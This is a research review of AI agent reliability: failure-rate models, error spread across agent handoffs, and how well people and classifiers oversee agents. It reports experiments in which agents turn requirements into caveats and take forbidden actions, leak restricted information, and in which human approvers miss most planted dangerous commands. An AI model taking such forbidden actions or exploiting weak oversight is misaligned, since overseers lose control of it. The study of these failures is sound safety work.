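The mismatch is much larger for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, the half-life model predicts a 94% success rate rather than 80%, so Opus 4.5's estimated failure rate at that length was about three times the predicted rate. METR estimates both horizons from a smooth curve fitted to successes and failures.

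METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours under the half-life model, but only about an hour and a half if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5. The Mythos figure therefore shows that agents can now complete much longer tasks, but not how often they fail on shorter ones. It also cannot be converted into a number of steps or handoffs, because agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same hour of human work.

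### Do failure rates really fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a curve whose failure rate can change over time. The rate falls if the curve's shape parameter, k, is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on, which would mean that an agent is most likely to fail near the start.

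He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value because of the wide gap between its two horizons, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspects there is too little data on any individual model. He also points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A company that wanted 99% reliability between reviews could not rely on these curves to set the interval.

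Differences between tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall. Suppose half of a company's contracts are simple, with a per-step error rate of 0.1%, and half are difficult, with a rate of 5%. The rate never changes within a contract. Nearly all the early failures come from the difficult contracts, so the runs still free of errors are increasingly the simple ones, and the average failure rate falls. About 80% of all runs are still free of errors after 9 steps, and 50% after about 56. The second number of steps is about six times the first, even though each contract follows the standard formula.

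Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of the type METR uses is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. Its two horizons therefore rule out the simple model in which all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but they can't show that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

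If an agent succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length, it might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases, because two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that tasks of similar length vary greatly in difficulty.

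Zhao then used such repeated runs to estimate whether failure rates change within a task, and found no clear evidence of a decline for any model. For all five of the most capable models in METR's first data release, the estimated rate rose. In the second release, Zhao got similar results for most of the ten leading models when using all tasks, but for none of them when using only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts rather than estimates.

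These results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, such as that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. The apparent rise could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao therefore recommends running agents on the same task at several lengths to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

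### Where mistakes entered 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for the origins of errors in the complete records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, most of them answering questions that required research. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each record in full and noted the earliest error that led to the failure, how it spread, and whether anyone noticed it.

In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If the 30-step contract followed both medians, the error would occur around step 5, while the first agent was still reading, and would show up around step 25, as the last agent began the payment. A gap this long gives a reviewer many chances to catch the error, but it also means the error affects most of the work.

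The study distinguishes seven ways in which errors persist or spread, and a run can show several of them.

| Pattern | What happens | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Agents keep and reuse a wrong belief or result | 74 |
| Observability debt | Information needed to trace the error is missing | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps create more chances for an error | 38 |
| Drift | Work moves away from the goal or plan | 36 |
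| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 |
| Resource exhaustion | The run exceeds its budget | 18 |
| External impact | Effects outside the system remain after a restart | 0 |

The standard formula describes only repeated exposure. Contamination appeared in almost twice as many runs as repeated exposure did, which fits the experiments where models carried their own mistakes forward. The zero for external impact reflects the choice of tasks, because almost none of the runs changed anything outside the system.

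In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. They responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. However, the sample included only failed runs, so it excludes any that agents completely rescued. Neither a recovery rate nor a per-step error rate can be calculated from this study.

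Claude's classifications also need checking, because Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate the same runs under the same protocol. They instead compared the step Claude chose as the origin of each failure with older human labels for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the mistake that a later step acted on.

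Claude also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have helped in 74% of runs, and human review in 33%. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of these safeguards, so the percentages are judgements about what might have worked.

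## What is lost or distorted when one agent hands work to another?

A handoff can drop a fact, change its meaning or pass on an error, but the damage does not grow by a fixed amount each time. Capable models can copy a list of facts through six handoffs with almost no loss. But when agents summarise or reinterpret the work, even one summary can weaken a firm requirement. The few experiments that have varied only the number of handoffs do not show a number at which risk jumps.

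### How a handoff differs from an ordinary step

An agent that continues its own work can usually read the full record, while an agent that receives a handoff often has only a summary, plan or report. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "coordination tax", because a team of agents has to compress what it knows into messages, which loses some information.

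Suppose the legal checker in the contract example finds that the vendor has recently changed its bank account. Company policy forbids payment until the finance department confirms the new account. The legal checker has read the policy, but the payment agent receives only a note. If the note leaves out the new account, the payment agent has no way to detect the problem. If the note mentions the account but calls the confirmation a formality, the payment agent may pay without waiting for it.

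A shorter record can also help. The self-conditioning experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that an agent may do better starting from a clean summary than after reading every earlier mistake. The effect of a handoff therefore depends on what the summary leaves out.

### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to requirements like the one about the bank account. They call such a requirement a blocker, because it forbids an action until someone meets a condition. A complete blocker has four parts, which in the contract example would be:

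- **Stop status:** do not pay the vendor.
- **Prerequisite:** confirmation of the new bank account.
- **Owner:** the finance department.
- **Fallback:** hold the payment and ask for confirmation.

In each test, a reviewer model with access to the full record first identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff, such as a summary or a plan. Finally, an executor model, given the handoff and the goal but not the full policy, chose an action from a list. The main experiment consisted of 1,296 of these tests with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker in every test, so a missed blocker did not cause the later failures.

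The researchers compared handoffs that contained the complete blocker with handoffs that changed it in various ways. When the blocker was complete, the executor never chose a forbidden action.

| How the blocker reached the executor | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| With the missing approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
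| After repeated descriptions of the task as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| As a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Alongside a similar earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed, with its structure preserved | 27.8% | 0% |

A blocker counts as "weakened" if the handoff presents it as a caveat, postpones it, or omits a necessary part such as the fallback. This broad definition helps explain why compression damaged almost every blocker but led to a forbidden action in fewer than a third of episodes. Leaving the approval to the next agent damaged fewer blockers but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions, perhaps because it made going ahead look acceptable.

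The rates also depend on the executor's instructions. The researchers told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. More cautious instructions would probably have led to fewer forbidden choices, as a later test confirmed. The models also differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of its episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of the blockers in its episodes were weakened. All the tasks were synthetic, and no agent could actually send a document or change a permission.

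### Why the compression results do not give a safe number of handoffs

In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues compared five ways of passing on a blocker, with 48 episodes for each.

| Procedure | Simulated handoffs | Framing that favours delivery | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blocker | – | No | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 1 | No | 25.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary handoff | 2 | No | 100% | 54.2% |
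| Compressed handoff | 3 | Yes | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive compression | 4 | Yes | 100% | 79.2% |

The table shows more forbidden actions with two or more handoffs than with one, but the procedures also differed in how much they compressed the text and in the format of the handoff, and the two longest added a consensus in favour of delivering the work. Any of these differences could have caused the rise. The drop between three and four handoffs amounts to two episodes out of 48, so it is weak evidence either way.

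The handoffs were also simulated. A single model wrote every stage and the final handoff in one response, so no separate agent had to interpret each message before passing it on. The researchers repeated some conditions with separate agents in LangGraph and in AutoGen, another multi-agent framework, and again found that compression weakened blockers. But they ran only eight episodes per condition in each framework and did not test how the result changed with each additional handoff.

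To measure the effect of the number of handoffs, researchers would have to keep the kind of summary, the instructions and the format the same across one, two, three and four real handoffs. The 54.2% figure shows that a routine-looking summary can cause serious trouble, but a company can't use that figure to decide whether to require human review after the first handoff or the second.

### Restoring what the handoff lost

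Sun and colleagues also tested whether repairing a handoff would change the executor's behaviour. They ran 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through two versions of the executor, for a total of 128 runs. Without repairs, the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. After the researchers restored all four parts of the blocker, it never chose one, and it recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, so the improvement came from both changes together.

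A related test with newly written handoffs suggests that the stop status matters most. Adding it alone reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite reduced it to 73.4%. In the contract, "finance has not confirmed the account" might not stop the payment agent, but "do not pay until finance confirms the account" probably would.

Changing the executor's instructions worked nearly as well. Telling it to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. This protects the company only if every later agent has the same instruction. If the payment agent refuses to pay but passes the same misleading note to a less cautious agent, the payment may still go through. A person who reviewed only the refusal would see a correct decision and might not notice that the note needed fixing.

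### Copying facts through six handoffs

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) comes much closer to measuring the effect of one more handoff. Each chain started with a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, budget and deadline. Over six handoffs, each agent rewrote the complete brief for the next agent, which saw only that message. The model, instructions and message format stayed the same within each chain. After every handoff, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

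With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handoffs in all five message formats. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the required format. Ordinary prose kept losing facts in later handoffs, but only 0.4 percentage points over the chain. In this setting, a review after the sixth handoff would have found hardly any more factual errors than a review after the first.

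The results were very different with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. When told to write prose and preserve every detail, it kept 96% of the facts after the first handoff and 82% after the sixth, an average loss of about three percentage points per handoff after the first. When it used JSON, a structured format with fixed fields, it kept 80% after the first handoff and 75% after the sixth, so most of the loss came at the first handoff. A reviewer could look for that loss in the first message, but would have more reason to check again later if the model wrote prose.

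Zeng also deliberately introduced an error in chains run by the small model, using a program to replace one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. The wrong name survived to the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. Later agents could not recover the correct name because nothing else in the message identified that person. An error in a fact that others depend on, such as a contract price used to calculate tax, could spread further or be easier to detect.

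Agents may lose more information in practice than in Zeng's test, because Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief, whereas many real agents have to decide what matters. *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)* warns that telling agents to transmit a message "as accurately as possible" may make it artificially stable. Giving the strong model an extra question at each handoff had no detectable effect on accuracy in Zeng's test, but the model still had to reproduce the full brief afterwards. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that the two results differ because agents in such pipelines transform the content instead of copying it.

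Earlier experiments adapted the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked changes in the tone, difficulty and length of texts passed along chains of models. The texts tended to drift towards certain properties, which depended on the model and its instructions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used chains of translations and found more distortion in longer chains. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the model's output reduced the distortion.

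These experiments vary the number of times a text is passed on, which most studies of agent workflows do not. But a text can become more cheerful or lose some nuance in translation without causing a practical error, such as a payment to the wrong vendor. *Lost Before Translation (2026)* adds human readers at the end of similar chains to measure how earlier changes affect people's understanding. This is closer to a human reviewer's situation, though the agents only rewrite texts, with no larger task to complete.

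### Errors that spread through business workflows, and errors that stop

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated business workflows with different roles, permissions and sources of information, and ran each one with ten models. In one workflow, a finance manager personally favours an 18% discount that the pricing committee has not approved. In one run, a summary left out that the discount was unapproved, an agent recorded the request as reviewed in the customer database, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved the discount. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether someone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

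The researchers checked the documents at each stage, which shows roughly how the error develops. The decision's status was wrong in 2.1% of the first summaries, 28.7% of database entries, 25.3% of sales forecasts and 25.0% of final emails. Most of the increase came at the handoff from summary to database, and the rate then stayed fairly level. The database had a status field, which may have led agents to give a definite answer when the decision was still open. When the work went through a second round, 32% to 40% of the documents had the wrong status.

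Another kind of error became less common. The first summary misrepresented how certain a statement was in 93.8% of cases, compared with 36.0% of final emails. These percentages cover different sets of documents, and each stage does a different job, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of handoffs. Simply counting handoffs can still be misleading, because one error can appear suddenly at the second stage while another is already present in the first summary.

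In a separate workflow, agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract. In 149 of 240 runs, they bypassed the reviewer who had access to the necessary policy, but the failure persisted through approval in only 6 runs. Later stages can stop an error before it reaches the customer, as they did for 60 of the 96 errors that appeared during handoffs in the discount workflow.

Another workflow provided much less protection. An agent asked a specialist for information on behalf of someone who did not have permission to see all of it. Over 90 runs, the specialist disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the agent passed it on to the requester in 70 of those cases. The specialist could have asked what the requester had permission to see, but it never did. One poorly designed handoff can be more dangerous than several with useful checks between them.

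Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the request included the requester's permissions. In 20 new runs, the restricted information never reached the requester, and the agents still completed the task. The researchers tested this fix with only one model, but the result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents need to receive the restriction itself, not just a description of the situation.

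### Do teams of agents make more errors than one agent?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of teams on six benchmarks, testing 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The single agents and the teams had similar computing budgets. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned work and checked the results.

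The researchers report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not how much more often teams failed. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The figures also don't show that more handoffs lead to more errors. The independent teams amplified errors more than the centralised ones, even though independent agents never exchanged messages with each other and centralised agents exchanged many with their coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator's checks.

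The type of task also had a large effect. Centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for single agents, but only 28.2% of the time on a planning task in the game Minecraft, compared with 56.8% for single agents. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time, but a short sequence of game moves has little to divide up. In one example, the team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check the inventory, which added handoffs with no corresponding benefit because neither job needed its own agent.

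A coordinator also does not guarantee that a team will correct errors. *From Spark to Fire (2026)* models the spread of an error as a balance between the rates at which agents adopt it and drop it. For the centralised team, the best-fitting drop rate was zero, and the error eventually reached every agent. A coordinator can stop errors by checking incoming work, but any error it accepts can spread to the whole team.

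### When agents amplify an error, and when they reduce it

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to an error and used the results to predict how it would spread through a team. Their method, REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one with an error inserted. It measures how much the error changes the text each agent receives and how much it changes the text the agent produces.

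In the simplest version of this idea, each agent in a chain multiplies the error it receives by m, so after n agents the error is mⁿ times its original size. After five agents, the error has shrunk to about a third of its original size if m is 0.8, and grown to about 2.5 times its original size if m is 1.2. The standard calculation for long tasks treats every mistake as permanent, so it can't represent a chain in which errors shrink.

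REPA's full model gives each agent its own response, distinguishes kinds of error, and adds up the effects of every path through the team. Across three models, its predictions of which setups would be most affected had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the paths between agents. It predicts how much the content changes, not the probability that a task will fail.

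The number of agents that receive an error directly also matters. When Yu and colleagues gave false information to every agent through the shared task description, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had correct information, which probably helped them resist the error. If the first agent in the contract workflow misreads the price and all the others rely on its summary, the error is closer to a shared one, even though only one agent made it. Yu and colleagues compared six workflow structures, but they did not lengthen a single structure one handoff at a time.

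### Using another agent to remove errors

If a receiving agent can question or check what it receives, a handoff becomes an opportunity to correct mistakes. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can ask a brief question before the work continues. To find out what goes wrong, they first examined 824 logs of multi-agent work and classified the errors into four groups:

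- **Corrupted information (36.8%):** the message contains a wrong fact, value or structure.
- **Missing information (29.1%):** it omits a necessary detail, such as a unit or a condition.
- **Unclear references (27.3%):** the agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing.
- **Wrong capabilities (6.8%):** the receiving agent is unsuited to the task.

AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four existing multi-agent systems on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When GPT-5 asked the clarifying questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. A single question resolved 82.5% of the cases of missing information but only 49.5% of the capability problems, since a clearer request does not make an agent more capable.

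Clearer handoffs may not account for all of the gains. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so GPT-5's questions could have given them useful hints as well as asked for clarification. This is less of a concern for AgentAsk itself, which used a model with only four billion parameters. Because the systems kept their original structure, the results show the value of asking questions at existing handoffs, but not whether fewer handoffs would have worked better.

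The table shows how error removal affects the risk of a longer chain. It gives the probability that the work contains an error after different numbers of handoffs, using rates invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that each handoff has a 5% chance of introducing an error into correct work and some chance of removing an existing error.

| Handoffs | Correct at the start, no errors removed | Correct at the start, 25% chance of removal | 30% chance of an error at the start, 25% chance of removal |
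|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 17% | 17% |

Without correction, the risk keeps growing. With a 25% chance of removal, it levels off at about 17%, which is the 5% chance of introducing an error divided by the sum of the two chances (5 / 30). If the work starts with a higher risk than that, more handoffs reduce it. To know whether a sixth handoff is riskier than a fifth, a company would therefore have to measure how often its agents remove errors as well as how often they add them.

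The chance that a checking agent removes an error depends heavily on what the agent can see. In Zeng's chains, even an excellent checker could not have restored the right name from the message alone. Ma and colleagues studied a workflow in which agents investigated the cause of an incident. When a powerful manager falsely blamed a vendor, the agents' published reports repeated the accusation in 20.0% of runs. The researchers then added an independent check against the evidence before the report became official, and none of 20 new runs repeated the accusation, although they again tested the repair with only one model. In the contract workflow, the equivalent would be a checker that looks up the finance department's confirmation itself instead of relying on another agent's summary of it.

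## How often do people check agents, and how many errors do they catch?

People still check most deployed agents often, but they seem to catch few of the errors that matter. In the largest experiment, testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, and only about one in twenty after they had answered fifty prompts. Reviewers are much better at catching errors when something visibly fails. None of the studies below counted handoffs, so they provide only indirect evidence about a handoff limit.

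### How long coding agents run before a person steps in

The most detailed data on practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions, and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, where it sees each call in isolation. In the Claude Code data, a "turn" runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. One turn can contain many of the model calls that other software counts as turns.

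| What Anthropic measured | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | Claude Code turns |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Claude Code turns |
| Automatic approval of every action | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code sessions |
| Interruptions by the user | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code turns |
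| Some human involvement | 73% | Tool calls by customers' agents |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% | Tool calls by customers' agents |

These turn lengths don't measure how many steps an agent took, because a faster model does more in 45 seconds and several sub-agents can work during the same turn. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to a rapid increase in new users.

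Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Longer turns may also explain part of the increase in interruptions. If experienced users allow longer turns, they have more time to interrupt each one, even if they watch no more closely.

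Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In about a third of cases, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed, so these data measure how often people step in but not what share of errors they catch.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions applies to single tool calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random at that rate, about 21% of 30-step tasks would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in workflows like the vendor contract, which is supposed to end in a payment. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly.

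A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore check least closely on long tasks, where an error can affect the most later decisions.

All of these figures predate a change in Claude Code's default permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans stopped asking for permission by default in August. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) now checks each tool call, and the software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limit brings in a person based on how many actions the classifier blocks, not how far the work has progressed. Anthropic's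 *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Ten steps in deployed systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers more than coding agents. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. It reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 47% take fewer than five. This is the closest thing to a survey of review intervals.

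The evidence for the 68% figure is thin. Of the 306 respondents, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and the result on steps covers only 60 systems, so 68% is about 41 systems. Even with a random sample of 60, the true share could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, events and an online course, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They also describe the limit as "at most 10" steps in one place and "fewer than 10" in another, so it is unclear whether the 68% includes systems with exactly ten steps.

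The survey covers the step limits builders chose, but not how well those limits worked. For example, Pan and colleagues did not compare how many errors people caught after five steps and after fifteen. In the interviews, teams said they limited steps because problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable or users needed a fast response. Some of the short intervals may reflect short jobs, because 16 of the 20 teams used workflows with a fixed sequence of tasks. The interviews took place in 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If newer models make fewer errors per step, the same builders might now accept a longer interval.

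Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the output. One agent recommended how to deal with technical incidents, and engineers carried out the recommendations themselves. Two other teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample can reveal errors the model was confident about, which experts would miss if they saw only the doubtful answers.

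Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who oversee coding agents. The developers reported trouble reviewing code the agents had written, although 16 used agents several times a week and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which draws on the same interviews, some also assumed the agent would follow its plan. In the contract workflow, a manager who assumed the same might approve a plan to ask for 60 days to pay and then not check whether the final contract allows 60 days.

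### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Interviews cannot show how many errors such shortcuts let through. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance which outputs are wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and typed, and signals such as heart rate, and also asked for participants' own assessments.

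Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence but misread it.

A misread price in the vendor contract would be a silent defect. If every later agent copies the wrong price, the documents will all agree. A general check, such as confirming that the totals add up, would miss the error, but comparing the price with the vendor's original offer would expose it. A handoff limit would determine when the reviewer checks the contract, but not which comparison they make. Asking reviewers whether they feel sure would not help much either.

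Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it carefully. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but the interviews could not show how long that lasted. Several participants deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is often reasonable, but others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped evaluating the work.

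### How much review a reliability target requires

A company that can't review everything has to choose which outputs to send to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding how much human review an agent needs to reach a given level of reliability. In the test case, an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also reports its confidence. An oversight policy then determines which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. The method selects the policy that requires the least human review while meeting the reliability target on one set of cases, then tests that policy on new cases.

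Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the questions correctly. To reach a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 answers.

The amount of review needed depends on how well the review policy picks out wrong answers. Suppose two agents each make 20 errors in 100 audits, and a clinician reviews the 30 answers with the lowest confidence from each. If the first agent's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, all 20 of its errors could be among those 30. If the second agent's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, only about 6 would be. A clinician who catches 90% of the errors they see would then find 18 of the first agent's errors but only between 5 and 6 of the second's, because about 14 would never be reviewed.

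These percentages depend on what Chatrath and colleagues assumed about human reviewers, because their method uses a model of the reviewer as an input. If reviewers were less accurate, an agent would need more review to reach the target, and below some level of accuracy no amount of review would be enough. The target is also modest, since it allows almost one wrong answer in four.

In the audit, the clinician reviews a finished answer, so researchers can compare policies by replaying saved results. Replay can't test a handoff limit, because a review partway through a workflow changes what the agents do next. A company's old logs contain only what happened without such reviews, so to find out what a review after the third handoff achieves, the company would have to run or simulate the workflow with the reviews in place.

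### How many dangerous commands people stop

Permission prompts provide the best direct evidence on detection, because researchers can plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

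The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of these, or about 5%, which was an even lower rate than on the full set. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on how well it catches the errors the first one missed. A company that adds human review after an automatic check should therefore not expect reviewers to catch the remaining errors at their usual rate.

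There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify making its own classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often either check would stop a harmless one. Willison, the software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make agents safe, but he notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

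Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that detection falls as people do more reviews. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been doing different work or may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

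Testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands near the start, and fatigue can't explain those misses even if it explains the whole later drop in detection. Reducing the number of prompts might raise detection from 5% to 17%, but most of the commands would still get through. How the software presents a request and what the person knows about it may therefore matter more than the number of earlier requests.

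Real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they catch. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The experiment is much stronger evidence because every planted command should have been refused.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or turned off approval prompts for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. A workflow that officially requires frequent approval may therefore involve much less of it in practice.

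Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

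### What older research on attention can add

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines. Three of their findings seem relevant, but each comes from work that resembles a different form of agent review.

In laboratory studies of vigilance, people who watch for rare signals usually detect fewer of them as time passes. Their task resembles that of a user who watches an agent and is supposed to interrupt when something goes wrong. It is less like a checkpoint review, where the reviewer can read at their own pace and the error may be a plausible sentence instead of a signal they would recognise at once. The studies support keeping periods of watching short, but they can't show how many handoffs should come between reviews.

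Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less because it usually works. It probably applies to AI agents too, since their users described the same thing to Dissanayake and colleagues. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, though no study cited here measures this. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its contracts and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, so 2% of contracts go out with an error. If a better agent makes errors in only 1% of contracts but reviewers catch just 20% of them, 0.8% of contracts go out with an error. The company still sends out fewer contracts with errors, but the improvement is 2.5-fold, compared with a fivefold improvement in the agent itself.

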